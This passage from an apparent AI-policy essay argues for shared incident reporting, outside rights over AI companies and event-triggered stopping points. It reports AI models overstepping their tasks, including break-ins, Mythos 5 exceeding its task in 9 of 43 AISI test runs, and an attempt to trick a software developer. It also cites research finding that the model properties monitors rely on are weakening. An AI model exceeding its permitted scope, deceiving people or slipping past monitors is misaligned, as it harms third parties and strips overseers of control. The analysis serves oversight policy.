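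Reports are also useful because a company's first explanation may be too favorable to the company. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of the configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic retreated from this at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier publications about its models. NASA had also listed the faults in the shuttle's booster joints before Challenger and had kept flying.

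AISI also published its own incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. A government tester can evidently make the same kind of mistake as a company, so both should report to the same pool.

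A pool of incident reports works only while people can still see what the models did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let AISI's monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This is a reason to set up the pool soon.

### What outsiders can refuse

Outsiders have mostly influenced a programme when it needed something from them. Cambridge's council could refuse to let laboratories work in the city, and insurers could refuse to cover the next rocket from Xichang. The software developer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick had no more say in the test than the farmers in Guizhou had in rocket launches.

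AI companies need land, power and local permits. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment in the United States, and more than a dozen states have considered a moratorium on new data centres. Communities near wind farms and gas wells wanted a say and a share of the benefits, and the magazine draws on that history to recommend that developers consult residents early.

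This gives residents a say over electricity bills and land, but hardly any over the models. A company can train the same model somewhere else, and the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may live thousands of miles from the data centre. Local opposition may slow AI down a little by making computing scarcer, but making AI less dangerous would take other rights, such as a right to comment before an AI regulator or a right to compensation. Transcripts record what a model did and when, which could make compensation simpler than it was for the families in Los Paseos. But the companies hold the transcripts, so a court would need the power to demand them.

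### When to stop and who decides

Japan's Fifth Generation project stopped on a date fixed at the start, and the American supersonic airliner stopped because its funding needed a yearly vote. A yearly vote would be too infrequent for AI, because on Jaffe and Sherburn's faster measure, models would become 16 times as efficient between votes. It would be better to tie stopping points to events, such as the start of a large training run or the first use of a new model in AI research.

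AISI did something like this after its own incident. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and publicly named three things it would do before resuming: tighten controls on internet access, monitor the tests as they ran, and rethink how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing by the start of October, about eight weeks after it disclosed the incident. AISI also had no customers to lose and no rival waiting to overtake it.

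A company can write down a trigger in advance, as Anthropic did with its threshold for faster research, but it also decides whether the trigger has been reached and can rewrite the policy. A stopping point would hold better if an outside body judged the trigger and the same rule covered every leading company, so that none fell behind the others by stopping. American law could do both for companies in the United States, but Chinese companies would be free to continue unless Beijing agreed to a similar rule.
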